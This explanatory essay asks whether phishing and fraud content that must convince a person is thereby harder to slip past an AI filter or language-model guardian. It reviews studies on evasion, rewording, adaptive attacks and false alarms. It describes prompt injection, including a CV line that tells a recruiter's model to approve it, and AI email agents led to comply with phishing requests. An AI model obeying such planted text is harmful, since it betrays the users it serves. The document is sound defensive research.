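# Attacks that must fool a person and an AI guardian at once

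## The target, the guardian and the question

Attacks that work by deceiving people often have to get past an AI system first. Examples include phishing, in which messages and web pages pose as something trustworthy to extract passwords or money, and much other online fraud. Mail services, web browsers and chat platforms run software that inspects incoming material and blocks it or adds a warning when it looks harmful. The attacker therefore has to fool a machine and a person with the same content, although the two respond to different things in it.

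A fraudster might pose as a building firm's real supplier and email an accounts clerk a bill for a believable delivery of timber, adding that the supplier has changed banks. The firm's mail filter scores the email before it arrives and may hold it back. If the filter lets it through, the fraudster still needs the clerk to open the bill, believe that the supplier sent it and pay into the new account. This is a form of business email compromise, to which IC3, the FBI's centre for complaints about internet crime, attributes $3 billion of losses in 2025, second only to investment fraud.

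The clerk is the target, the person the attack has to persuade or mislead. The mail filter is the guardian, an AI system that inspects content or behaviour to protect a person, by blocking or by warning. The email has a legibility requirement, which means that it works only if a person can read or perceive it and takes from it what the attacker intends. A fraudster could scramble the invoice until no filter recognised it as an invoice, but then the clerk would not recognise it either and nobody would pay. Much malicious content has no such requirement. A computer virus, for example, has to run, but nobody has to understand its code. The disputed question is whether the legibility requirement helps the defender by making it harder for the attacker to get past the filter.

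Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) came close to naming this condition in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, where they sorted attacks on machine classifiers by what the attacker can submit. A thief who wants to unlock a stolen phone by face recognition can hold anything in front of the camera. A spammer's message must still deliver its advertisement, and Gilmer and colleagues call such input "content-constrained". They call input "non-suspicious" when it can be anything that a person would take for real. Their example is a sound clip that makes a home voice assistant misbehave while somebody is in the room listening. The fake invoice has to satisfy both conditions, because it must carry the request for payment and also pass for an ordinary bill.

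How hard the requirement is to meet depends on what the person wants. Gilmer and colleagues describe a pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright detector. The viewers want the stream to get through, so they will tolerate a cropped or re-filmed picture as long as they can follow the fight, whereas a clerk has no such reason to overlook flaws.

### How a guardian reaches a verdict

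The older kind of guardian is a machine-learning filter trained on thousands of messages or pages that people have labeled harmful or harmless. Training adjusts the numbers inside the filter until its output matches the labels as often as possible. A simple filter takes a list of features, such as the short runs of letters or words in an email, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a score. Larger filters use a neural network to work out the features, but their last step can be much the same. In *PhreshPhish* (2025), a dataset and benchmark for phishing websites, the last step of one such filter is $f(x) = \sigma(W \cdot x + b)$, where $x$ is the network's numerical summary of the page, $W$ holds the weights, $b$ is a fixed offset, and $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1.

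The guardian acts when a score is above a threshold, which somebody has to set. A miss is a harmful email that scores below the threshold and gets through. If a harmless email scores above it, the guardian blocks the email or shows a warning, which is a false alarm. Evasion is when an attacker causes a miss by getting the guardian to classify harmful content as harmless.

Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms, and because fraud is rare, the extra false alarms outnumber the extra frauds caught. Suppose a firm receives 10,000 emails a day, ten of them fraudulent. A filter that misses two of the ten and stops one genuine email in a thousand holds up about ten genuine emails a day. If a lower threshold cuts the misses to one but stops one genuine email in a hundred, the firm catches one more fraud a day and holds up about ninety more genuine emails, some of which will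 be invoices.

Microsoft leaves this choice to its customers. Its Defender for Office 365 grades suspected phishing by confidence (low, medium, high or very high) and by default reserves the most severe action for the top grade. Administrators can raise the setting in three steps, the last of which treats even low-confidence suspicions as very high, and Microsoft warns that each step makes false alarms more likely. The product can respond to a suspicious email in ways that range from silently deleting it to only showing a notice that the recipient doesn't often get email from this sender, which leaves the final decision to the target.

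A language-model guardian works from written instructions. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), which announced two models of this kind, contrasts them with conventional classifiers. A conventional classifier is trained on examples that people have labeled according to a policy, a document that defines what counts as harmful. The classifier never receives the policy itself and has to infer it from the labels. The safeguard models take the policy and the content together and return a conclusion with the reasoning behind it. A developer can change the rules by rewriting the policy, whereas a classifier would need new training. Because reasoning takes time and computing power, OpenAI often runs small, fast classifiers first and gives its own reasoning model only the content they flag.

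The instructions for checking a suspected phishing page can be quite short. The prompt in *Small Language Models for Phishing Website Detection* (2025) tells the model to act as a cybersecurity expert and gives it the page's web address and HTML, the code from which a browser builds the page. The model is told to check things like login forms, wording and whether the address fits the content, then rate the page from 0 to 10, where 0 to 2 means phishing is very unlikely and 9 or 10 means an obvious attempt. This guardian too produces a number, so somebody still has to choose the threshold for treating a page as phishing.

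Commercial products mix the two kinds. Bawa, Lim and Lu (2025), in *Using AI to stop tech support scams in Chrome*, describe how Chrome detects web pages that pretend the visitor's computer has a virus. When a page behaves like one of these scams, for example by trying to take over the keyboard, Chrome runs a small language model on the visitor's device to extract signals, such as the page's intent, from its contents. Chrome sends these signals to Safe Browsing, Google's service for spotting dangerous sites, which combines them with other information about the site to judge whether the page is probably a scam. If it is, Chrome shows a warning. Microsoft likewise combines large and small language models with ordinary machine learning to classify email threats. For text-only fraud, the category nearest to the fake invoice, Microsoft has trained language models to infer the sender's aim from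 the wording, since such an email may contain no dangerous link or infected file.

### What the guardian receives

A guardian can judge only the content it receives, which may differ from what the clerk receives. Rendered text is what appears on the screen, while raw text is everything in the underlying file, including what the screen does not display. Google (2023) describes how spammers use look-alike letters, invisible characters and keyword padding to mislead text classifiers. The first two can make a sentence look ordinary to a reader while the classifier receives something quite different. Google rebuilt the component of Gmail that turns text into numbers so that such manipulation would affect it less. Another remedy is normalisation, which converts content to a standard form, such as the text a person would see, before a guardian judges it.

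A guardian can also work from a screenshot. *How Can We Effectively Use LLMs for Phishing Detection?* (2025) compares language models that receive a page's web address, its HTML, a screenshot, or some combination of these. The screenshot is closest to what the target sees, but it leaves out where the links lead. The guardian and the target may still see different pages, because a website can serve one version to a security crawler and another to a visitor. This is one reason Google put its model on the visitor's device.

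When the danger is in a conversation, the guardian may need to read all of it, because a deception that unfolds over twenty messages may contain no single message that looks wrong. OpenAI built its safeguard models to classify user messages, an AI's replies or full chats. Invoice fraud can also unfold over many messages. Microsoft reports that attackers use AI to keep up long exchanges with the people they mean to defraud.

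Besides the content of an email, a mail filter has evidence that the clerk rarely looks at. Kumaran (2022), in *Understanding Gmail's spam filters*, lists the sender's network address and domain, whether bulk senders have authenticated themselves, and what other users did with mail from the same source. Microsoft's filter can learn who normally writes to whom, so it can treat a familiar name on an unfamiliar address as suspicious, however convincing the invoice is. The legibility requirement does not constrain this evidence. The evidence is not decisive, since Microsoft points out that mail from a look-alike domain can pass the authentication checks because the sender does own the domain. But an experiment that gives a guardian only the words of an email withholds part of what a working filter would use.

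### Three arrangements of person and AI

People and AI systems can stand in three different relations to an attack, and only one of them poses the question cleanly.

In the guarded-person arrangement, the person is the target and the AI is the guardian. Examples are the fake invoice and a manipulative chatbot whose conversations a second AI monitors. An attack succeeds only if the guardian passes the content and the target understands and believes it. This is the clearest case of the question because the target must understand the same content that the guardian inspects. If a fraudster rewords the invoice to get past the filter, the clerk reads the reworded version. If having to be understood makes attacks harder, the effect ought to show up here, as invoices that pass the filter but don't convince the clerk, or that would have convinced the clerk but were blocked.

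In the hijacked-assistant arrangement, the attacker targets the AI, and the person is a bystander who might notice. The usual method is indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker places instructions in an email, file or web page so that an AI system reading it follows them. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's language model to approve it for interview. This can work because a language model has no built-in boundary between the material it processes and the instructions it should follow.

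Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) observe in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the US standards agency's catalogue of attacks on AI, that the person at risk is often the AI's own user. The attacker doesn't need the user to understand the attack text and would generally prefer that the user never read it. But the attacker may need concealment, meaning that the user sees no sign in the AI's answer that someone has hijacked the AI. Like legibility, concealment restricts the attacker, but it requires the person to miss something rather than to understand the text. These cases can therefore show how hard it is to control an AI without alarming a human observer, but not how hard it is to persuade that observer. They are also directly relevant to guardians, because a language-model guardian processes the attacker's text and might follow an instruction buried in it. Bawa and colleagues list prompt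 injection among the possible exploits for which Google was seeking solutions.

In the double-check arrangement, an AI produces content, such as a report or software, and a person and another AI both check it. There may be no outside attacker. The danger is that both reviewers miss a fault in the work, whether planted or accidental. As with the invoice, the fault has to get past two checks, so these cases can show whether people and AI systems overlook the same faults. If they do, the second check adds little. But the legibility requirement applies only in part, because the person has to find the work acceptable, while a flaw in a program does damage whether or not anyone understands it. Vassilev and colleagues expect the risk from subtly manipulated AI output to grow as users rely on it more.

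### Perturbations and adaptive attackers

An adversarial perturbation is a change made to an input so that a machine classifier gets it wrong. In the textbook case, someone alters the pixels of a photograph so slightly that people see no difference, but the classifier puts the picture in another category. This kind of perturbation deceives only the machine, so it is relevant to the guarded-person arrangement only when the same content must also mislead a person.

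An adaptive attacker learns how the guardian responds and changes the attack to suit. If a filter quarantines a fraudster's first invoice, the fraudster may reword the next one. A more patient fraudster may study the filter before sending anything.

If attackers settle on a method first and stick to it, Gilmer and colleagues argue, the defender can collect samples and train a filter against them. An attack that depends on the filter has no such fixed pattern, because it changes whenever the filter does. Vassilev and colleagues write that researchers have repeatedly published defences after testing them on weak attackers, and that stronger attacks have then broken those defences. They call for tests against strong adaptive attacks. A guardian's results on a fixed collection of old phishing emails measure how well it does against people who were not trying to beat it.

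## Why the need to be understood might help the defender, and why it might not

Adding a mail filter can't help a fraudster who sends fake invoices to an accounts clerk, as long as the clerk still reads as carefully as before. Any invoice that gets past both the filter and the clerk would also have fooled the clerk alone, so a second barrier can only lower the attacker's success or leave it unchanged. This is true even of a filter that deletes emails at random.

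The legibility claim, which is stronger, is that content people can understand and believe is less likely to get past the guardian than content the attacker can choose freely. If this is true, the clerk makes the filter's job easier, because the fraudster has to write something the clerk will act on, which rules out many emails that would have slipped through. If it is false, the filter would do just as well against attacks that nobody had to read.

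Part of the stronger claim is true by logic alone, because the legibility requirement only takes options away from the attacker and so can never help them. Gilmer and colleagues point out that a more powerful attacker can always mimic a weaker one, so an attacker who is free to submit anything can still submit a convincing invoice. When a test finds that a defence holds up better against the freer attacker, they treat this as a sign that the test was incomplete. The dispute is about how much the requirement hinders the attacker. It may not hinder them at all if plenty of convincing invoices pass the filter.

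### Joint success and repeated tries

Suppose, with invented figures, that a fraudster sends 1,000 different fake invoices to 1,000 similar firms. Half of them would convince the clerk who read them, and the filter passes 5%, or 50 invoices. If the filter is equally likely to pass convincing and unconvincing invoices, about 25 of those 50 will convince the clerk and succeed. The joint success rate is 0.5 × 0.05, or 2.5%.

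Multiplying the two chances gives the wrong answer if they are related. If the 50 invoices that pass the filter are all too clumsy for any clerk to believe, no fraud succeeds, and if they are all convincing, all 50 succeed. When the chance of persuading the person is $p$ and the chance of passing the guardian is $q$, joint success lies between $\max(0, p+q-1)$ and $\min(p, q)$, which here means between 0 and 5%. The second barrier guarantees only the upper limit. If the legibility claim were true of this batch, joint success would be below 2.5%. For example, if five of the 50 invoices that pass are convincing, joint success is 0.5%, and the filter has passed 1% of the convincing invoices and 9% of the unconvincing ones.

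To test the claim, a researcher needs to try each email on both the filter and the readers. Testing the filter on one set of emails and the readers on another can produce the 50% and the 5%, but the joint rate could still be anywhere in the range.

Even a low joint rate gives limited protection if the fraudster can keep trying. The chance of at least one success in $n$ independent tries at rate $r$ is $1-(1-r)^n$. At 2.5% a try, 40 tries give $1-0.975^{40}$, or about 64%. If a better filter halved the rate, the fraudster would need about 80 tries for the same chance. How much protection a low rate gives therefore depends on how much work each try takes. A mass email takes almost none, whereas a forged correspondence with one firm may take days.

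The formula also assumes a fixed success rate, but either side can change it. The 2.5% is an average over 1,000 invoices, of which 25 worked. A fraudster who learns which 25 worked can resend them and succeed far more than 2.5% of the time, until the defender identifies and blocks them too. Tries are also not always independent. If the filter has blocked an invoice once, sending the same invoice 40 times will probably achieve nothing.

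### Spam filtering as a game

The idea that evasion costs the attacker something with the reader goes back at least to research on spam in the 2000s. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, modelled spam filtering as a game between a classifier and an adversary. Their filter is of the simple kind that adds up word scores, and a word's score depends on how much more common it is in spam than in ordinary mail. The spammer can change words, at a price for each change, and looks for the cheapest set of changes that brings the total below the threshold. Call the original message $x$ and its cheapest disguise $x'$. The spammer sends the disguise only if

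$$W(x, x') < \Delta U$$

where $W$ is the total price of the changes and $\Delta U$ is what the spammer gains by getting through. The limit reflects the reader, because a spammer has no use for an email so heavily altered that it no longer sells the product.

Dalvi and colleagues tried this on mail from a linguistics discussion list, with 481 spam emails and 2,412 genuine ones. They counted each spam email that got through as a gain of 20 for the spammer and each word change as a loss of 1, which allowed about 20 changes per email. The ordinary filter missed 94 of the unaltered spam emails. When the spammer could add innocent words, it missed all 481. Added words leave the sales pitch intact, so they do little to put off the reader. When the spammer could only replace words with synonyms, which alters the pitch itself, the filter still missed 408.

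They then built a filter that expected these disguises and estimated how likely it was that a spammer had made each innocent-looking email by altering a more obvious one. This filter missed 93 emails with added words and 164 with synonyms, so using synonyms worked better against it than adding words. The comparison is rough, because the two scenarios represented text differently.

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, made the link with persuasion explicit. Their spammer starts from the email that makes the best possible sales pitch, $x^a$, and every departure from it makes the email less effective:

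$$a(x) = \sum_i a_i\,|x_i - x_i^a|$$

In the spam experiment, each $x_i$ records whether a word is present, so the cost is a weighted count of the words that differ from the ideal pitch. The product's name would have a larger weight $a_i$ than most other words. This spammer doesn't know how the filter scores words and has to learn by seeing which messages it blocks. Against filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages, getting a message through took a median of 10 to 34 word changes, depending on the filter and the vocabulary available. These medians exclude runs in which the search failed at the start (16% for one filter and 28% for the other).

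Neither experiment measured how the changes affected readers. Dalvi and colleagues assumed a penalty for each change. Lowd and Meek gave every word the same weight in their experiment, so deleting the product's name counted no more than adding any common word. The models show how an attacker would be restrained if changes made the message less effective on readers, but researchers still need to test whether an email 34 words away from the ideal pitch sells any less.

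Six conditions determine whether the attacker's need to be understood helps the defender much. The first two concern what the guardian receives and how evading the guardian changes the message.

### The guardian receives what the person reads

If the clerk sees one text and the filter receives another, the clerk's need to understand the email doesn't limit what the fraudster can feed the filter. Padding exploits this difference a little, because the filter counts words that the clerk can skip, and invisible characters exploit it fully.

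Engineers can close much of this gap. The attacker has to persuade the clerk through what appears on the screen, so a guardian that reads the rendered text, or normalises the text first, receives every word meant to convince the clerk. This is harder to achieve when the deception moves outside the channel that the guardian inspects. An email may ask only for a phone call, which leaves the filter with a harmless-looking request to judge while the fraud takes place over the phone.

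### Changes that evade the guardian damage the message

The best evidence for this condition comes from experiments on reviews. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) examined two programs that replace words with synonyms until a classifier changes its label for a review from favourable to unfavourable, or the reverse. The replacements were supposed to preserve the meaning, but one program turned a "riveting" film into a "baffling" one. People rated whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale where 4 meant "agree" and 5 "strongly agree", and the average scores were 3.28 for one program and 2.70 for the other. When the researchers tightened the first program's rules so that its output kept its meaning and grammar by human standards, its success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%.

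Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) nearly stated the legibility claim in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* They argued that spam, phishing and fake news have to fool people as well as get past a detector, and that most text attacks would fail to fool people. They showed 378 people reviews altered by nine attack programs. The participants recognised 60% of the altered reviews as computer-altered and put 28% in a different category from the original.

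The 28% figure overstates the damage, because participants also disagreed with the official label on 11% of the unaltered reviews. For four of the nine programs, people labelled the altered texts about as accurately as the originals, and an attacker would presumably choose one of those programs. The participants also knew to look for computer-altered text, unlike a clerk opening the mail.

A more serious objection to applying these results to fraud is that the programs began with a given text and changed it word by word. A fraudster needs no particular wording and can have a language model rewrite the whole email. *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (Toth, Gruschka and Bisztray, 2025) cites earlier tests in which such rewording substantially reduced the accuracy of Gmail's spam filter and other established products. Rewriting can even improve the email for its reader. *SoK* (Chen, Wu and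 colleagues, 2025), a review of 56 studies of phishing written by language models, reports that these messages evade detection partly because they contain fewer spelling and grammar mistakes. Correcting a mistake makes a fake invoice both more believable to the clerk and less suspicious to the filter.

Newer guardians may depend less on wording. Toth and colleagues took 3,300 emails and had a language model write six variants of each with the same intent. The variants lowered the accuracy of one guardian, Qwen-2.5-72B, but Gemini-3.1-Pro was as accurate on them as on the originals, or up to two percentage points more accurate. The researchers didn't test whether the variants would have convinced a person.

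### What misleads people does not also mislead the guardian

Pressure and flattery may sway a clerk, but a guardian can treat them as warning signs. In *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?*, Modzelewski, Golik and colleagues (2026) had language models rewrite persuasive passages from news articles, diplomats' posts and online debates, then asked four models to pick out the persuasive texts. They measured detection by the F1 score, which falls with both misses and false alarms. Compared with the human originals, the score was about 5% higher when the rewriting made the persuasion stronger and about 20% lower when it made the persuasion subtler.

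This result supports the legibility claim only if the subtle versions persuade people less, because the claim predicts that attackers lose persuasiveness when they evade detection. Two annotators checked a sample of the generated texts and judged nearly all of them persuasive, but Modzelewski and colleagues did not measure whether the texts changed any reader's mind. Detecting persuasion is also a different task from detecting fraud, since charity appeals and genuine payment reminders are persuasive too.

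Little of the other evidence connects the two sides. Chen and colleagues report that people recognise phishing more easily when it relies on scarcity, such as an offer about to run out, and less easily when it adds an appeal to authority. But they found that few studies measure whether attackers get what they want, such as clicks or payments, and warn against treating fluent text as proof of effective phishing. Recognising a phishing email doesn't always stop a person from clicking.

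The need to be understood might not help the defender, mainly because a good forgery can deceive a person and a machine for the same reason. Gilmer and colleagues consider an attacker who has to pass a face-recognition checkpoint with human guards beside it. They think the attacker's best option would be a high-quality prosthetic disguise that fools both the guards and the camera. Designers can close the gap between rendered and raw text by bringing the guardian's input closer to what people perceive, but if the guardian also judges appearances as people do, it may make the same mistakes.

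### The guardian has the facts it needs

A fake invoice could match, word for word, the email that the real supplier would send after changing banks, so neither the filter nor the clerk could tell them apart by wording. *Attacks by Content* (2025) treats this problem as general. It cites findings that human experts do no better than chance at spotting falsehood and that generative AI can imitate a truthful style well enough to defeat language tools too. It proposes that AI systems check the claims they encounter, as professional fact-checkers do.

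The need to be understood helps the defender here because the fraudster can't remove all of the revealing content. The fraudster can reword almost everything, but to get paid, the email must tell the clerk which account to use. A guardian with access to the supplier's records can check that account number against them, however well the email is written. Without the records, it can judge the email only by its style.

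More basic facts about an email also help. When Toth and colleagues gave Gemini only the subject and text of each email, it passed 33 phishing emails as valid and flagged 398 valid ones as phishing. Adding the sender, links and attachment names cut these errors to 13 and 215. The extra information also led Gemini to classify one email as valid even though it was labeled as phishing. The researchers discovered that the label was wrong and the email was a genuine inquiry from a researcher at MIT Lincoln Laboratory.

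The benefit may be smaller in practice. The researchers' rules for generating emails allowed genuine emails to use official domains but limited phishing variants to look-alike or invented ones. A fraudster who had taken over the supplier's real mailbox would send from the supplier's real domain, so the address would not reveal the fraud.

### False alarms are few enough that people heed warnings

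A guardian could stop every fake invoice by blocking all invoices, but it would block the genuine ones too. The need to be understood makes this problem worse in one respect, because it pushes the fraudster to imitate genuine mail, and a filter strict enough to catch good imitations will also stop some genuine mail. Dalvi and colleagues considered false alarms the main harm in spam filtering, and ran their experiment with penalties for them of 10, 100 and 1,000 times the penalty for a miss. Raising the penalty from the lowest level to the highest increased the ordinary filter's misses from 94 to 165, before the spammer had disguised anything.

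Current language models differ in the same way. When Toth and colleagues gave models only an email's subject and text, Qwen flagged just 29 valid emails as phishing but passed 1,190 phishing emails as valid, while Gemini passed 33. Reducing false alarms also makes a filter easier to evade. Lowd and Meek set their filters to flag 10% of genuine mail, although they thought that inconsistent labels inflated this figure. A firm that wanted fewer false alarms would have to raise the threshold, and a spammer would then need to change fewer words to get under it.

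False alarms do a different kind of harm when the guardian only warns, as with a second AI that alerts people to a manipulative chatbot. Someone who has seen twenty mistaken warnings may ignore the next one, so an attack can succeed even though the guardian detected it. The defender's best response is to be strict only about requests that are both dangerous and rare. Few genuine emails ask a firm to pay a supplier into a new account, so phoning the supplier about each one takes little time, and the fraudster has to make that request to get the money.

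### The guardian's performance holds against adaptive attackers

When Dalvi and colleagues let their filter and spammer adapt in turn, the filter's performance kept swinging between two levels. Innocent words that the spammer used in one round looked suspicious in the next, so the spammer dropped them, and then they became useful again. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues reported that adaptive attackers had broken 12 published defences for language models, most with success rates above 90%, although the original papers had reported rates near zero for most of the defences.

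Unlike those attackers, a fraudster must also convince a human reader, and cannot test messages on a clerk as freely as on a filter. The spammer in Lowd and Meek's experiment needed a median of between 9,000 and 261,000 test messages, depending on the filter and the vocabulary, to find a disguise that required few changes to the message. No clerk would read thousands of trial invoices, and one who noticed a fake would be wary of the next and might warn colleagues. This is the best reason to expect the need to be understood to slow an adaptive attacker. The need to be understood offers less protection against a fraudster who writes to thousands of firms, because each clerk sees only one attempt.

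## Spear-phishing emails tested on people and on language models

In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) came close to testing the same emails on people and on an AI guardian. Spear phishing is phishing written for a particular person or small group, such as a fraudster's email to a firm's accounts clerk about the firm's real supplier. The researchers counted how many recipients clicked on such emails, then had language models judge a larger collection that included many of them.

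### How many people clicked

The 101 participants signed up through flyers and email lists at universities, expecting targeted marketing emails. The researchers didn't mention phishing until afterwards, to avoid making people more cautious. They randomly divided the participants into four groups and sent each group a different kind of email. In the group that received ordinary phishing emails, 12% clicked the link, compared with 54% for emails written by human experts, 54% for fully automated AI emails, and 56% for AI emails that a person could correct before they were sent.

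Each group had about 25 members, so one click changes a rate by about four percentage points, and the experiment was too small to distinguish 54% from 56%. The gap between these rates and 12%, which was three people, is too large to be due to chance. All four rates may be too low, because only 60 of the 101 participants either clicked or claimed their gift card within a week, and some of the others may not have been reading their email. The link led to a survey, so the experiment didn't measure how many of those who clicked would have given away a password.

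When participants explained their decisions, about 40% of the answers in the two AI groups mentioned personal details as a reason for trust, compared with none in the ordinary-phishing group. The most common reason for suspicion was the sender, because the researchers had to use their own domain. Eleven of the expert emails went out with a formatting mistake that turned the last few lines into one long link, but eight of the eleven recipients clicked anyway, and only one mentioned the mistake.

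### What the language models flagged

The researchers first gave 20 emails, 15 of them phishing, to five language models. They asked each model what the email was for and, separately, how suspicious it was on a scale from 1 to 10. The models caught noticeably more phishing when asked about suspicion, probably because a phishing email appears to have an innocent purpose. A model can correctly answer the question about purpose by describing an email as an invitation to join a research project, without considering whether the project exists.

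When asked whether emails were suspicious, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, flagged all 15 phishing emails and none of the five genuine ones. Heiding and colleagues write in their introduction that asking this way did not increase false alarms. Claude's result is consistent with that, though it rests on only five genuine emails, but their results section describes extensive false alarms by Mistral, another of the five models, when asked this way.

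Claude then rated 381 emails from 0 to 100% on how likely they were to be suspicious, based on the sender's address, subject and body. At a 50% threshold, it flagged 97.25% of the 363 phishing emails and none of the 18 genuine ones. GPT-4o, the only other model in this larger test, did far worse.

| Kind of email | Participants who clicked | Emails Claude flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary phishing | 12% (a single email) | 43 of 53 (from other sources) |
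| Written by human experts | 54% (a single email) | 9 of 9 |
| Written by AI for the participants | 54% without human help, 56% with it | 51 of 51 |
| Written by AI for invented people | Not sent | 250 of 250 |
| Genuine | Not sent | 0 of 18 |

A rate of 97.25% means that Claude missed about ten of the 363 emails. It caught only 81% of the 53 ordinary phishing emails, which accounts for all ten misses. It must therefore have flagged all 51 AI-written emails that participants had received, although about 28 of the recipients had clicked. Because the participants and Claude judged the same emails, joint success can be counted directly instead of estimated from two separate rates. If Claude had blocked every email it flagged for these participants, none of the 51 would have worked. The sample is small, and a true miss rate of up to about 6% could still produce no misses in 51 emails.

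The table is only a loose test of the legibility claim. Claude did best on the kinds of email that people found most convincing, which appears to support the claim, but participants never received the 53 ordinary emails, which came from online collections and a researcher's inbox. The AI-written emails also came from the researchers' own domain, a weakness unrelated to their persuasiveness. Claude often gave the sender as its reason for suspicion, as the participants did.

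The researchers took steps to avoid ordinary mail filters, but they didn't try to get the emails past Claude or revise any email in response to a language model's verdict. The 97.25% detection rate therefore doesn't apply to an adaptive attacker.

### False alarms and the guardian's instructions

Claude flagged none of the 18 genuine emails, but that sample is so small that the result is weaker evidence than its record on phishing. If a guardian wrongly flags a share $f$ of genuine mail, the chance that it flags none of 18 emails is $(1-f)^{18}$. This falls to 5% when $f$ is about 15%, so we can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 15%. At a firm that receives 10,000 genuine emails a day, a 15% rate would mean about 1,500 false alarms a day. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a thousand would take about 3,000 genuine emails with no false alarms.

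Hasan, BusiReddyGari and colleagues (2025), in *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models*, tested three models, each with three sets of instructions, on a more realistic mix of 180 genuine emails and 20 phishing emails. Depending on the model and instructions, 16% to 66% of the flagged emails were genuine. That share would be higher in a mailbox with less phishing.

Litvak (2026), in *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface*, tested how a guardian's standing instructions affect its ability to catch phishing. Eleven models acted as email agents, AI systems that handle a person's mail, and decided on their own whether to follow the links in 2,000 AI-written emails, half of them phishing. Each model judged every email under ten sets of instructions, for a total of 220,000 verdicts. One model, GPT-4o-mini, missed under 1% of the phishing emails when its instructions prioritized security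 and 97% when they prioritized efficiency.

Averaged over the eleven models, the security-first instructions led to 7% misses and 57% false alarms, compared with 55% and 26% for the efficiency-first instructions. Telling a model to be suspicious therefore has much the same effect as lowering a filter's threshold. The 20-email test by Heiding and colleagues was too small to show this. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a later version of the model they favoured, flagged an average of 70% of genuine emails across six general sets of instructions. The emails and the task were different, so this doesn't contradict the earlier result, but it is a reason not to expect zero false alarms elsewhere.

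Litvak got much better results by telling the models to check whether the sender's domain matched the link's domain. GPT-4o-mini then caught 94% of the phishing emails with 4% false alarms. But the two domains matched in 98% of the genuine emails in the collection, which is more than in ordinary mail, where people often share documents through outside services. When Litvak tried 100 genuine emails whose domains differed, GPT-4o-mini blocked 72 of them. Attackers can also make the domains match, and GPT-4o-mini caught only 30% of the 73 phishing emails in which they matched. Most of the longer explanations that models gave for such misses cited the match as a sign that the email was genuine.

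### Newer emails and adaptive attackers

Chen and colleagues, whose review covers phishing written by language models, also tested ten detectors, five from academic research and five from industry. On their scale, 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. Nine of the ten did worse on AI-written emails than on human-written ones. The best academic detector, SecureNet, scored 0.78 on human-written emails and 0.53 on AI-written ones. The two sets of emails came from different sources, which may explain part of the drop.

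Two of their comparisons avoid this problem. The first varied only the method of rewording the same 1,600 phishing messages, and the detectors' results changed significantly. The second kept the instructions the same and varied only the model that wrote the emails, and the results changed again. SecureNet caught 7.4% of the phishing emails written by DeepSeek, while another detector caught 87.8% of them. A detector's high score on one model's emails is therefore a poor guide to its score on another's.

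Chen and colleagues also found that persuasive wording is a less useful sign of phishing when AI writes the mail. In human-written mail, phishing emails scored higher than genuine ones on every combination of persuasion techniques they measured. Most of these differences disappeared or reversed in AI-written mail, because language models made the genuine emails more persuasive too. A fraudster still has to persuade the recipient, but if more honest senders use AI to write their mail, it will be harder for a guardian to recognise fraud by its persuasive style.

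A large phishing trial on people doesn't ensure that the detector built alongside it will work on other emails. *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (2026) summarises an 11-month study of AI-written phishing aimed at about 9,000 staff. The study's researchers also built a detector with a reported success rate of 98.96%. Chen and colleagues tested a similar detector, also based on the T5 language model, on their own AI-written emails, and it did no better than guessing.

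Simple rewording is less effective against general-purpose language models. Hasan and colleagues had an AI reword 189 phishing emails. Three models had caught nearly all of the originals. Of the reworded emails, Grok-3 still caught every one, GPT-4o missed eight and Claude Sonnet 4 missed 24. But the AI reworded each email only once, without taking account of how the models responded.

Tan, Li and Zhao (2026), in *AgentPhishing*, tested a stronger attack that adapted the emails to the model's behavior. They began with six email agents that had caught every phishing email in a sample from older public collections. Four of the six did much worse against emails adapted to each agent, while those running on Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash did comparatively well. They then used what they had learned to attack nine other agents. Four of these caught fewer than 10% of the phishing emails and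 complied with the harmful request more than 45% of the time.

The samples were small, and no person read the emails. A language model judged whether they were realistic, and the agent was the target. The experiment therefore can't show whether the adapted emails would also have convinced an accounts clerk.

In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh (2026) had 70 people rate screenshots of emails for suspiciousness from 1 to 5. Real phishing emails averaged 4.44. AI-written phishing emails averaged 2.75, lower than the 3.11 that the same participants gave genuine emails. The genuine emails came from the archive of Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001, so they may have looked odd to present-day readers. The participants were also judging emails written for somebody else. The researchers tested detectors too, but on the requests an attacker would make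 to a language model, not on the finished emails, so the study can't show whether the emails people trusted would have got past an AI guardian.

The two 2026 experiments suggest that people and models are wary of some of the same things. In the study by Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues, the AI-written emails that participants found most suspicious mainly used invented threats, romantic approaches or offers of something in return. In a small test by Tan and colleagues, two agents caught every email that relied on authority and urgency. If open pressure alerts both the person and the guardian, an attacker may lose no persuasiveness by avoiding it, which counts against the legibility claim.

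### Whether AI helps attackers more than defenders

Despite Claude's success, Heiding and colleagues conclude that language models "increase the attackers' incentives far more than they benefit defenders". They estimate an attacker's income per email by multiplying the payoff from a successful fraud ($136), the chance of a click (54%) and the chance that a click leads to a payoff (2.35%, a median rate borrowed from online marketing). This comes to about $1.72 per email, while a fully automated email costs five cents and takes a minute of the attacker's time. They estimate that AI makes phishing up to 50 times as profitable.

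This calculation includes no guardian of the kind they tested. If every recipient had one that missed 2.75% of these emails, as Claude did across the whole collection, the attacker's income would fall to just under five cents per email, slightly less than each email costs to produce and send. At the highest payoff rate they consider, 7.9%, the attacker would still earn about 11 cents per email after costs, compared with more than $5 without a guardian.

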